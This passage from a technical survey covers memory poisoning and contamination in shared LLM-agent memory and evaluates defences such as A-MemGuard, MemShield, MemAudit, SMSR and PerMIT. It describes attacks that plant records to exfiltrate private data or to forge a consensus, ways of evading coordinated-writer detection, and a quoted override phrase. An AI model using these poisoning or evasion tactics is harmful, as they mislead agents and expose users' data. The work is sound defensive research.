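Filters can fail even when the original material is plainly bad. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. A model summarised each discussion as it progressed, and later agents read the summary and the message they were answering. A toxicity classifier scored every text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxic. All the summaries scored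 below the threshold, but later messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. When agents saw only the summary, the averages still differed by 0.097.

Cleaning the finished summaries reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, while cleaning the messages before summarising them reduced it to less than 0.001. The gap was about 0.14 with GPT-4o mini but only 0.015 with Llama 3.1 8B. The source was hostile, so this was not benign contamination, but the result resembles the one in EHRAgent, where cleaning the wording of a record failed because the convention was already in the code.

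### What similarity does in a recommender

Recommender systems depend on honest disagreement. In the first section's example, the plain average of the ratings for Item 5 is 3.25, but the system predicted 4.87 for Alice because it used only the ratings of the two users whose tastes resembled hers. User 4's rating of 1 did not harm Alice, and it would help someone who shared User 4's tastes. The system worked without determining whose opinion of the item was right.

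B's definition is correct for B and for anyone who works the same way. That makes it more like User 4's rating than like the careless ratings recommenders also receive, which are wrong even for the people who gave them. A shared memory that chooses records by topic cannot give the definition to people who work like B while keeping it from C.

The most direct solution would be to look for similar users. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models. Its system represents each user's history as a list of numbers, finds the two to six users with the most similar lists, and gives the model the five most useful documents from those users' histories. With Llama 3, drawing on similar users raised accuracy in choosing film tags from 49.4% to 53.4%. In the two tasks where the researchers varied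 how they selected users, random users gave the worst results and the most similar users the best. *ClusterRAG* (2026) sorts users into groups first, which reduces the computation needed to search among millions of users.

This is good evidence that similarity helps with matters of taste, but it may not help with a hospital's definitions. Alice and User 1 had rated the same four items, so the system could check whether they agreed. C has never told the agent what "last year" means, so the agent can't check whether C agrees with B. Their histories may look alike because they ask about the same patients, even if they report to departments with different rules. In a small team, C may also have no similar colleague.

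### Deciding who a record is for

Another approach is to decide in advance who should receive each record. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a system that assigns each lesson to one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. A lesson should reach only people for whom it is valid and who are allowed to see it.

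The researchers tested MIXUA with five simulated users who had different rules for documents, such as the file name and date format. A single memory store shared by all users raised the share of tasks completed by 11.5 percentage points over no memory, but the agents followed only 11% of the users' document rules, the same as with no memory. MIXUA's main versions raised completion by 13 to 16 points and followed 80% to 90% of the rules. Agents given another user's memory still completed about as many tasks, but followed only 21% to 33% of the rules. Knowledge of how to do a task was therefore useful across users, but document conventions were useful mainly to the user who set them.

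MIXUA can share a memory with one user or with all users, but not with a group. As MIXUA's designers acknowledge, a definition that belongs to the billing department therefore reaches either too few people or too many. Similarity weighting avoids this problem by giving each reader a different mix of contributors, so no one has to define the groups.

A record can instead include the situation it applies to. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) gives records "use when" and "avoid when" conditions, which a model compares with what the agent could observe before it acted. This could have prevented some of the contamination in Yang and colleagues' tests. The user who wanted cultures counted as lab tests said this was for a clinical dashboard, and the later user did not mention a dashboard. If the agent had stored that condition with the convention, it would have had a reason not to apply the convention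 for the later user.

When a user states no condition, the safest default is to apply the convention only to that user. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes that writing to shared memory should never silently widen a record's scope, so someone has to decide when to widen it. *MemoSync* (2026) lets developers extend a memory from one session to a whole project, or limit a memory from another project to the current session. In the *MemoSync* controlled study, the content of transferred memories matched developers' needs from the start, but the right scope became clear only as they used the memories.

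Even a careful choice of scope may not settle what C means. If B and C work in the same department and use the same reports, the agent can't tell from "count last year's patients" which period C wants, so it would have to ask.

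## Detecting poisoned memories and coordinated writers

Timing, common authorship and a common target helped expose fake rating profiles, and they also help to detect planted records. An attacker who needs several records will probably write them in one sitting. The records can reinforce one another only if the agent retrieves them for the same request, so they have to concern the same subject. Authorship is a better clue than it was in recommenders, where operators had to guess who controlled a set of separate accounts. If one account writes every planted record, operators can see this in a log of who wrote each record.

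Measuring deviation from the average rating does not carry over to agent memory, because memory records have no ratings to average. Comparing each record's embedding with the average embedding would mostly flag off-topic records, and planted records are seldom off topic. Defenders have therefore tried having a language model read the records or comparing what the records lead the agent to do.

### Judging records one at a time

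The simplest content check is to ask a language model whether a record looks malicious. Recommenders had no equivalent because a single rating contains no text to check. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini caught every planted entry in such a test, taking about 1.2 seconds for each. But those entries contained blunt phrases such as "override all safety checks", and the paper predicts that the check will fail when an attacker uses innocuous wording.

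Some harmful records look reasonable however closely a model reads them. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to prioritise emails that look urgent, which is usually sensible but would also prioritise urgent-looking phishing emails. It cites a benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. Dash and colleagues call these weak-signal attacks, because the attacker's text has no pattern that distinguishes it from legitimate content.

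The hardest case is a memory that misleads even though every experience in it is genuine. Pan and colleagues tested a language-model judge on their five kinds of poisoning, three of which use only real experiences. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge reduced the average attack success rate from 58.8% to 57.5%, and a keyword filter made no difference.

### Comparing what different memories lead to

A-MemGuard, the system that Wei and colleagues built, compares records with one another at the moment the agent is about to use them. It works as follows:

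1. The agent retrieves several records, usually four in the tests.
2. For each record separately, a model works out how it would answer the request and condenses its reasoning into a chain, such as "patient A → look up under → patient B".
3. A model compares the chains and rejects any that conflict with the rest or look unsafe.
4. The agent answers using only the records whose chains passed. It keeps the rejected chains as "lessons" and revises later plans that resemble them.

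This resembles the recommender scheme that examined only the neighbours about to contribute to a prediction and discarded one cluster. Both methods need enough honest contributions on the same question for the dishonest ones to stand out.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on EHRAgent, the clinical database agent. Without a defence, the planted records got through and the attack succeeded every time. The table shows the percentages with A-MemGuard and with an auditor, a language model that tries to remove suspicious content from the retrieved records. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods.

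| Model and retrieval method | Auditor: planted records get through | Auditor: attack succeeds | A-MemGuard: planted records get through | A-MemGuard: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 46.8 | 100 | 2.1 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 40.4 | 72.3 | 2.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 46.8 | 100 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 42.6 | 100 | 0 | 6.4 |

The paper's headline claim of an over 95% reduction matches the fourth column, not the last. An attack should not succeed more often than its records get through, so the end-to-end measure probably also counts some failures that have other causes. Against MINJA, which plants records through ordinary questions, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini. The agent's accuracy on ordinary clinical questions fell by up to 11.7 percentage points, and the defence roughly doubled the text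 the models had to process.

The researchers also tried the closest equivalent of a recommender's deviation score, averaging the embeddings of the chains and rejecting any chain too far from the average. Planted records got through every time at all five thresholds they tried, and the attack succeeded in 72% to 100% of cases. A version that clustered the embeddings blocked every planted record at two settings, but the agent then answered only about 40% of ordinary questions correctly.

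### When planted records are the majority

Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. But the defence compares only the records the agent retrieves, and an attacker can aim for a majority of those. If three of the four retrieved records lead to patient B, the honest one is the outlier. Retrieving more records makes a majority harder to achieve. In one series of tests, the attack success rate fell from 42% with two records to 4% with eight. Sunil and colleagues found that without this defence, retrieving more records helped the attacker.

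Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, designed an attack to win that majority. The attacker first plants three records stating that the agent has already validated a data source. Further records then cite the earlier ones as precedent, with a rising count of past runs. The agent skips validation because its own history indicates that the work is done. The researchers report that the attack defeated A-MemGuard because the forged records had become the consensus.

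The attacker in this study can write directly to the store and falsely label each record as the agent's own verified work, which an ordinary user may be unable to do. The study also introduces a detector, SENTINEL, which looks for structural signs of forged reasoning. It reduced the attack's success rate to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 genuine records. This result may not hold for other forgeries, because the team that built SENTINEL also wrote the forgeries from a small set of templates and did not test an attacker who knew the detector's rules.

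A misleading majority can also arise from real experiences. In Pan and colleagues' tests, an adapted version of A-MemGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 58.8% to 50.6%. Nearly all of the drop came from attacks that change the order in which the agent processes its experiences, where the rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. When the attacker chose which real experiences the memory kept, the rate rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%, and comparing the remaining experiences cannot restore the missing ones.

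### A-MemGuard in an outside test

In *PerMIT* (October 2026), Jiang, Bai and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, tested A-MemGuard on a different attack, called Trojan Hippo. An email plants an instruction in a personal assistant's memory to send the attacker private information when the user later raises a subject such as health or tax. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the assistant retrieved eight passages from its memory.

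| Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | Language-model auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 20 cases, so the rise from 20% to 25% on GPT-5.4 is one more successful attack and may be chance. Across all seven models, 41 of 140 attacks succeeded without a defence, 35 with A-MemGuard and one with the auditor. Even with so few cases, 14 successes in 20 on Kimi-K2.5 are hard to reconcile with a defence that stops 95% of attacks. A-MemGuard also reduced the average score on harmless tasks from 86 to 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 99 to 84 for GPT-5.4.

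One possible explanation is that A-MemGuard had less to compare. EHRAgent's records are worked examples of similar tasks, so they lead to comparable chains of reasoning. Eight passages from one person's emails and conversations may have no bearing on whether to send a message, in which case there is no consensus for the planted instruction to contradict.

The auditor did poorly in the tests by Wei and colleagues but was the better defence here. Jiang and colleagues used a version that discards suspicious records instead of trying to clean them. An instruction to send private data to a stranger is also easy to recognise. They reimplemented both defences themselves and compared them with PerMIT, their own system based on users' approvals. The result still fits the other tests, in which judging records one at a time was effective only when the text itself looked wrong.

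### Writers, times and contexts

MemShield is the closest descendant of the recommender methods that detected groups of fake accounts. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its first stage ignores the content of the records. It looks only at who wrote each record in a retrieved batch, when, and in what context, such as a particular session. For a batch of $k$ records, it computes three numbers:

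$$\text{burst}=\frac{\text{pairs written close together in time}}{k(k-1)/2}$$

$$\text{shared authorship}=1-\frac{\text{number of different writers}}{k}$$

$$\text{shared context}=\frac{\text{size of the largest group from one context}}{k}$$

In the researchers' example, an agent has to decide whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains corned beef. It retrieves four records. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in the same session, all with the answer yes. The fourth is an older definition from a wiki. Three of the six possible pairs of records are close in time, so the burst score is 0.50. There are two writers for four records, so shared authorship is 0.50, and three of the four records share a context, which gives 0.75. MemShield combines these numbers into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so it flags the batch without calling a language model.

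The second stage is meant for borderline batches. A language model estimates the probability that each record is malicious, and the highest probability becomes the batch's score. Setting the threshold remains a problem, because one model may give harmless records 0.2 and another 0.9.

Split-conformal calibration solves this by using batches known to be clean. Suppose the operator scores 30 of them and sets the threshold at the second-highest score. If a new clean batch comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/31, or about 6.5%. The general bound that Deshmukh and colleagues use is slightly looser:

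$$\Pr(\text{false alarm})\le\alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator aims for and $N$ is the number of clean batches. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $N=30$, the bound is about 0.082. It holds for any model, but only while new clean batches resemble the old ones, so a team that changes how it works has to recalibrate.

### What MemShield's results show

Across 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets, Deshmukh and colleagues found that MemShield had a median recall of 1.00, compared with 0.30 for the calibrated judge alone, and made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. Used alone as the judge, Mistral-7B gave so many clean records a probability near 1 of being poisoned that the threshold rose to 1 and it caught nothing, while Llama-3.1-70B rarely flagged anything and had a recall of 0.31. MemShield's first stage alone had an average recall of 0.99, so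 nearly all the improvement came from the information about writers, times and contexts.

The saving in judge calls depends on the share of batches that are poisoned, because the published algorithm sends the judge every batch that the first stage does not flag. Each test used 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones. The first stage flagged almost all the poisoned batches, about two thirds of the total, which accounts for nearly the whole saving. In ordinary use, almost every batch would be clean. The researchers set the first threshold to flag about 5% of clean batches, so the saving would be closer to 5%.

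False alarms would also be frequent, at roughly one in ten ordinary requests, because agents retrieve a batch for each request and the measured false-alarm rate was 0.096. That rate is above the bound of 0.082, which covers only the judge, not the first stage. It exceeded the researchers' target of 0.10 in 23 of the 48 combinations, although 30 clean batches are too few to measure each rate precisely. If one batch in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 1% of flagged batches would be poisoned. Recommender operators had the same base-rate problem.

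MemShield can also flag notes from honest people, because they too write in bursts. Suppose a colleague moves a server and writes three notes about it that afternoon. When somebody asks about the server later, the agent may retrieve those three notes and an older one by someone else. The three numbers are then 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, as in the sandwich example, so MemShield flags the batch. This could happen often in a small team with one expert on each subject. The problem may be worse in practice than in the experiments, because they used question-answering and code datasets, for which the researchers presumably had to assign the writers and times themselves.

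Evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, indicates that these clues occur outside the laboratory. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents with a hidden common operator by comparing their posts, names and activity in ten-minute windows. It found one message that 136 differently named agents had posted 2,411 times in total. Two other agents were active together in 61 of 64 windows. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that much of the coordination on the site lasted less than a day. Because grassroots organising can look the same in the data, the paper recommends that people review the evidence before treating a group as malicious.

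### One record, or several over months

If the attacker plants only one record, MemShield's first stage has nothing to detect. If the other three records in the batch come from different people, months and contexts, burst and shared authorship are both 0 and shared context is 0.25, the lowest and least suspicious values a batch of four can have. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude single-record attacks from MemShield's scope and define a coordinated attack as one with at least two planted records in the batch. Recall was 0.73 with two planted records, 0.93 with three and 1.00 with four or more.

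An attacker who needs several records can disguise the connection between them. The table shows how much recall remained.

| Disguise | Recall |
|---|---|
| A different writer for each record | 0.73 |
| Writing times spread out | 0.87 |
| Writers, times and contexts all varied | 0.47 |

Spreading the records over months removes the burst, as it did for attackers who added a few fake accounts a week. If the records all come from one account, shared authorship still links them. Using several accounts removes that clue too, but this is harder for an employee, who may have only one company account, than for a visitor to a public service, who may be able to open dozens. Group detection therefore still depends on identities being scarce.

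The attacker has less need to take these risks than a seller who uses fake rating profiles, because one planted record can be enough. If the agent writes new records based on it while serving other people, the new records may carry those people's names and later dates, which would hide their common origin.

### Audits after something goes wrong

An operator who has seen the harm can look for the record that caused it. MemAudit, which Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, introduced for this purpose, combines two scores. For the first, it removes one retrieved record $m$ from the memory $M$, runs the request again and checks whether the harm disappears:

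$$\text{influence}(m)=h(M)-h(M\setminus\{m\})$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the result is harmful and 0 otherwise. For the second score, a smaller language model rates how strongly a record contradicts others on similar subjects. MemAudit ranks the records by a weighted average of the two scores and deletes those at the top. Computing the first score is like deleting a suspicious account and recalculating Maya's prediction, except that the agent must repeat a whole task for each new run.

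Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on memory stores that MINJA had poisoned. The table shows the attack success rate in percent before and after the deletions, and the rate that remained when they used only one of the scores.

| Task and model | Before | Influence only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
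| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Deleting the same number of records at random made little difference. But the good results depended on giving the influence score a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. An operator would have no known attack to tune the weight on, and the best weight might differ from one store to another.

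MemAudit also stopped working when there were too many planted records. On the question-answering task, it eliminated the attack when planted records made up 20% of the store, but at 25% the attack succeeded between 40% and 70% of the time. On the shopping task, MemAudit stopped working somewhere between 15% and 24%. The influence score fails because planted records can substitute for one another. If either of two records is enough to cause the harm, removing one changes nothing, so both receive a score of 0. Planted records that agree with one another also contradict their neighbours less. The auditor could remove records in pairs or larger groups, but the agent might then retrieve other planted records in their place. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory in such cases, which would also discard whatever honest users had added since.

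None of this can begin until somebody notices the harm. In the experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, such as the purchase of a particular toothbrush brand. A hospital would have to discover that a plausible number was wrong, and would need logs detailed enough to repeat the request.

An audit could also find the cause of benign contamination, since rerunning user C's request without user B's definition of "last year" would give the right count. But MemAudit would then delete the definition, which B still needs.

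## Votes, endorsements and reputation for shared memories

No detector catches every planted record, and single records are the hardest to catch. Designers of shared memories have therefore begun to borrow recommender-system methods that limit how much any one contributor can change the result, but the memories are text, which is harder to combine than ratings.

### Voting on answers from different samples of memory

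Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, adapts the principle behind PORE, which trains many recommenders on small random samples of users and lets them vote. An agent can switch to a different sample of memory without retraining, so SMSR holds a new vote for every question:

1. The agent retrieves the 20 records most similar to the question.
2. It picks five of them at random and answers from those alone. It does this five times, with a fresh pick each time.
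3. A second model, the judge, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The most common label wins, and the agent returns the first answer that has it.

Suppose that one of the 20 records is a planted one. Each pick has a 25% chance of including it. In the worst case, every answer based on it is malicious, so the attacker wins if at least three of the five picks include it. The probability of this is

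$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{i}\,0.75^{5-i}\approx 10.4\%$$

Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, such as how much an employee may spend without the finance chief's approval. With no defence, a single planted record misled the agent on 14 of the questions. With 20 genuine records in the store and the vote in place, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a separate test, the attacker planted the false policy through ordinary conversation with the agent, and the vote reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

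The protection weakens quickly when there are more planted records or fewer genuine ones:

| Planted records | Records retrieved | Upper bound on attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 40.2% | – |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4% | – |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The agent would have to retrieve 57 records for every question to bring the bound back to 10% against three planted records, which one employee could write in a few minutes. SMSR samples records, so an account that plants three of them counts three times, whereas PORE samples accounts, so everything an attacker contributes under one name is either in a sample or out of it. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. Sampling authors instead of records might work better where each person has only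 one account.

Like PORE's vote, this one works against true records that only one person has written down. Such a record appears in most of the picks 10.4% of the time. In Sharma's tests, accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, so most of those questions probably did not depend on a single record.

Sharma also compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which let through only 3.8% of attacks. The paper calls the two results comparable because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a difference that large over 450 trials each is unlikely to be chance. The simplified version answers once with memory and once without, and discards the memory if the answers differ. Without memory, a model has no information about a company's internal rules, so this check would probably discard many genuine records. SMSR's advantage is that an operator can calculate the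 worst case in advance, but it needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

### How a minority of identical answers can win

Votes are easy to count when every model outputs a film title, but harder to count when answers with the same meaning are worded differently. Suppose that two of an agent's five answers rely on the planted record and give the spending limit as $50,000. In the other three, the agent says it does not know the limit, using different words each time. A program that counts identical answers finds two votes for $50,000 and one for each of the others, so the planted answer wins with two of the five votes. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. A false claim is usually specific and easy to repeat, while there are many ways to express uncertainty.

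In one run of the 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when a program counted identical answers and 13.3% of the time when it counted the judge's labels for the same answers. The 13.3% rate was low by chance, because the rate with labels was 37.8% over 450 trials. Sharma did not repeat the count of identical answers, but counting labels probably reduces the attack's success rate by a factor closer to 2.5 than to seven.

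The labels are also a problem because each test question came with a correct answer and the answer the attacker wanted, and a deployed system has neither. If a judge could recognise malicious answers without them, it could reject those answers and no vote would be needed. A more practical judge would group the answers by meaning without deciding which was right.

The proof also has a gap, because the published algorithm has no rule for ties. With three possible labels, two malicious answers can tie with two answers of another kind. When the attacker reworded the planted records, the measured rates were slightly above the bound for one, two and three records (43.1% against 41.5% for one record). This may be due to chance or to ties.

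### Endorsing an exact record

PerMIT, the system by Jiang and colleagues, acts before the agent answers by controlling which records the agent may use without a check. Text from emails, web pages or other tools starts out untrusted. When the agent tries to use some of it, such as by putting a stored phone number into an email, the software shows the exact text and its intended use. The user, or a language model acting for the user, accepts or rejects it. In a shared memory, the system logs each acceptance as an endorsement, which is one identity's approval of one exact record.

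The rules for counting endorsements are strict:

- An endorsement applies to the exact text. If somebody changes a word, the new version starts from zero, so an attacker cannot collect approvals for a harmless record and then edit it.
- It also applies to one tool. Approval to put a text into an email does not count towards running it as a command.
- Only an identity's first logged decision on a record counts, however often that person uses it.
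- The record needs a quorum of *N* endorsements. In the experiments *N* was ten, and in the main simulations the ten had to come from at least two groups, such as organisations, with no more than five from each.

If the record reaches the quorum and nobody has objected by the end of the review period, it becomes "community-confirmed", and every agent may use it with that tool without asking.

A single rejection freezes this process, although people can still use the record after checking it themselves. Honest reviewers make mistakes, so a freeze without an appeal would block many good records. If reviewers accept good records 90% of the time, the chance that ten in a row accept one is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so about two thirds of good records would be frozen.

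PerMIT therefore refers each disputed record to a panel of the next 31 eligible users who need it and have not judged it before. Each member's decision to accept or reject the record for their own use counts as a vote. Twenty acceptances clear the record and 12 rejections evict it. A full panel always reaches exactly one of these totals, because 20 and 12 add up to one more than 31. A cleared record still needs its ten endorsements, but panel members' acceptances can count towards them.

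If reviewers accept good records 90% of the time and one panel member is an attacker, the panel would wrongly evict a good record in fewer than one dispute in 10,000. When panels repeatedly overrule a user's objections, that user temporarily loses the right to freeze records, which stops an attacker from blocking everything.

### The bound on promoting a poisoned record

A poisoned record can become community-confirmed in two ways. Either every reviewer misses the problem, or somebody objects and the panel overrules the objection. Jiang and colleagues proved that the chance of success in any one attempt is at most

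$$B=(1-q_{\mathrm{pre}})^{N-f}+\sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s}\binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\mathrm{pan}})^{h}\,q_{\mathrm{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the quorum, and $f$ is the number of identities that the attacker ever controls.
- $k$ is the number of panel seats, $m$ is the number of acceptances that clears a record, and $f_s$ is the number of the attacker's identities that qualify for a seat.
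- $q_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the chance that an honest reviewer rejects the poisoned record before any dispute, and $q_{\mathrm{pan}}$ is the chance that an honest panel member does. Both are minimums, which means they describe the reviewers who are easiest to fool.
- $h$ is the number of honest panel members who accept the record.

The first term covers the case in which nobody objects. All of the attacker's identities endorse the record, so the other $N-f$ endorsements have to come from honest reviewers who miss the problem. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching it and the attacker needs four honest endorsements, the term is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If the attacker needs only one, the term is 30%. Once the attacker holds $N$ identities, the exponent is zero and the term is 1, because the attacker can supply the whole quorum.

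The second term is the chance that the panel clears the record. In the main example, the quorum is ten and the attacker has two identities, one of which qualifies for the 31-seat panel. Each honest reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the poison, both before a dispute and on the panel. The first term is therefore 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. The panel clears the record only if at least 19 of its 30 honest members accept it. Each has a 40% chance of doing so, which makes the second term 0.83%. The two terms add up to 0.90%.

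Most of that risk comes from the panel, and the panel term does not contain $N$. A larger quorum therefore cannot bring the total below 0.83%. Better reviewers can, as the same formula gives for other values:

| Chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison | Bound with a quorum of 10 | Bound with a quorum of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.90% | 0.83% |
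| 70% | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Doubling the quorum hardly changes the bound, while raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% reduces it about fortyfold. A very small quorum is still dangerous. In one setting, Jiang and colleagues found that raising the quorum from three endorsements to 14 cut the bound by a factor of 58. The drop was this large because, with a quorum of three, the attacker, who had two identities, needed to fool only one honest reviewer.

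The bound applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can reword a rejected record and try again. If each attempt had a 0.9% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. PerMIT therefore limits how often each identity can submit records, and penalises publishers whose records a panel evicts.

Jiang and colleagues checked the bound with five billion simulated attempts. They tried nine attack strategies, including stopping at the first rejection and resubmitting, and none exceeded the bound. In another simulation, 120 users shared 122 records, two of them poisoned. By relying on one another's endorsements, users avoided an average of 2.36 approvals each, or 38% of the total. The researchers chose the reviewers' accuracy in every simulation, so the results support the counting rules but cannot show that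 real reviewers catch 60% of poisoned records.

### Reviewers that share a model

The simulations also tested reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes. As their verdicts became more correlated, more poisoned records became community-confirmed and the panels evicted more good ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and different users.

Eight independent reviewers who each miss a poisoned record 40% of the time will all miss it only 0.07% of the time. If the eight are copies of one model that always reach the same verdict, they will all miss it 40% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. Real copies will sometimes disagree because they see the record during different tasks. But if one poisoned record in ten exploits a weakness that every copy shares, at least 10% of poisoned records will get through however many copies review them.

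The proof remains valid in this case, but it guarantees almost no protection. $q_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the chance that the next reviewer catches the poison after all the earlier ones have missed it. If seven copies of a model have accepted a record, the chance that an eighth will reject it may be close to zero. An operator who used one reviewer's average catch rate for $q_{\mathrm{pre}}$ would therefore overestimate the protection.

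Even agents with genuine identities may not judge memories independently, because agents at hundreds of unconnected companies may all run on the same few models. Recommender researchers had less reason to worry about this. They feared that one person might control many accounts, but they could assume that the genuine accounts belonged to different people with different tastes.

### Communities of up to 90 agents

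Jiang and colleagues also ran PerMIT with live agents and no people. Communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents worked on customer-service tasks for a simulated phone company, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's records. Each community used a single model family throughout, so the runs lacked the variety of reviewers that the researchers recommend.

The researchers submitted 12 records that contained direct injections, and none became community-confirmed. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If such attacks worked 20% of the time, all 12 would still fail about 7% of the time. The researchers did not search for wording that would fool the reviewers, which they name as an open question. Records that mislead without containing instructions would be a harder test.

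To test whether the confirmed records were useful, the researchers gave them to new agents on 24 unfamiliar tasks, with two attempts at each. The table shows average task completion, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the communities of 90. The last two columns also show the number of records in brackets.

| Model | No shared memory | Community-confirmed records | Unfiltered shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
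| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 79.9 (48) | 88.2 (71) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 (64) | 89.6 (66) |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 96.9 (45) | 100.0 (70) |

The confirmed records helped Sonnet and Kimi substantially, while GLM-5 had little room to improve. But all three models did better still with the unfiltered records. The comparison included no attacks, so it measures the performance lost to filtering but not the harm that filtering prevents. Sonnet's filtered memory had about a third fewer records, and its score was eight points lower. The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

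In a second group of tasks, set in a bank, shared memory made no detectable difference. The agents could already look up what they needed in the bank's documents, whereas the phone tasks depended on things agents could learn only by trying. Similarly, in ShareMem, people with plenty of their own experience gained little from other people's.

When the community had 90 agents instead of 24, the average number of reviews per agent was about the same for Sonnet and lower for the other two models, while the number of confirmed records rose from 7–12 to 45–64. In the smallest community, disputed records stayed frozen because clearing one took 20 acceptances and there were only 12 agents. Many real teams are no larger than that, and although they could use a smaller panel, it would be easier to fool.

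### Confirmation by use in cq

PerMIT's reviewers judge a record before they know how well it works. Mozilla.ai's cq, which lets coding agents share what they have learned, relies more on agents' experience of using a record. Its first announcement, *cq*, states: "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." For example, an agent searches cq before connecting to an unfamiliar payment service and may find a warning that the service reports some errors with a code that normally means success. After acting on the warning, the agent can confirm it or flag it as wrong or out of date.

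In *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a design draft for cq, a record starts with one agent, can move up to that agent's organisation and may finally reach a public commons. The number of independent organisations that confirm a record matters more than the number of agents, so confirmations from three agents at three organisations may justify more confidence than confirmations from 800 agents at two. Confidence in a record starts to fall if nobody confirms it for a set period, such as 90 days. Contributors gain reputation when others confirm their records.

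The draft also considers asking contributors to stake money that they would lose if their records proved bad. Wilson calls the risk "Pay to Pollute". A rich company could treat the lost stakes as an advertising expense and fill the commons with advice such as "Always use our API". This would be a push attack that uses records instead of ratings. Wilson would give stakes less weight than independent confirmations and human review, and suggests making it cheap to confirm an existing record but expensive to introduce a new one. But after paying once to introduce a record, the same company could cheaply confirm it through many small organisations that it controls. The diversity rule works only if somebody checks that the organisations are real and separate.

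As the last safeguard, a human reviewer has to approve every record before it enters the commons. Wilson acknowledges that a reviewer can judge whether a record looks correct, general and safe, but cannot recreate the conditions in which an agent learned it. Reviewers would lose privileges if other users often flagged the records they had approved, which is an influence limit applied to reviewers instead of contributors.

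Most of these rules have had little public testing. In March 2026, Mozilla.ai had a working prototype with local storage, sharing within a team and a screen for human review. According to *cq exchange*, the announcement of a hosted version that spring, any agent could search the public commons, but nobody outside Mozilla.ai could add or nominate records. The company was still building the process for outside contributions. At that stage, the safety of the commons depended on how careful its editors were, and it provided no evidence of how well reputation or diversity rules would withstand a determined attacker.

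Confirmation by use also depends on agents noticing when advice fails. Coding agents often do, because a program crashes or a test fails. But an agent that gets a plausible wrong number, as the hospital agent often did, would probably confirm the record that had misled it. Confirmations from many organisations would not fix this if all their agents ran on the same model and overlooked the same error.

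### Reputation that an attacker can spend

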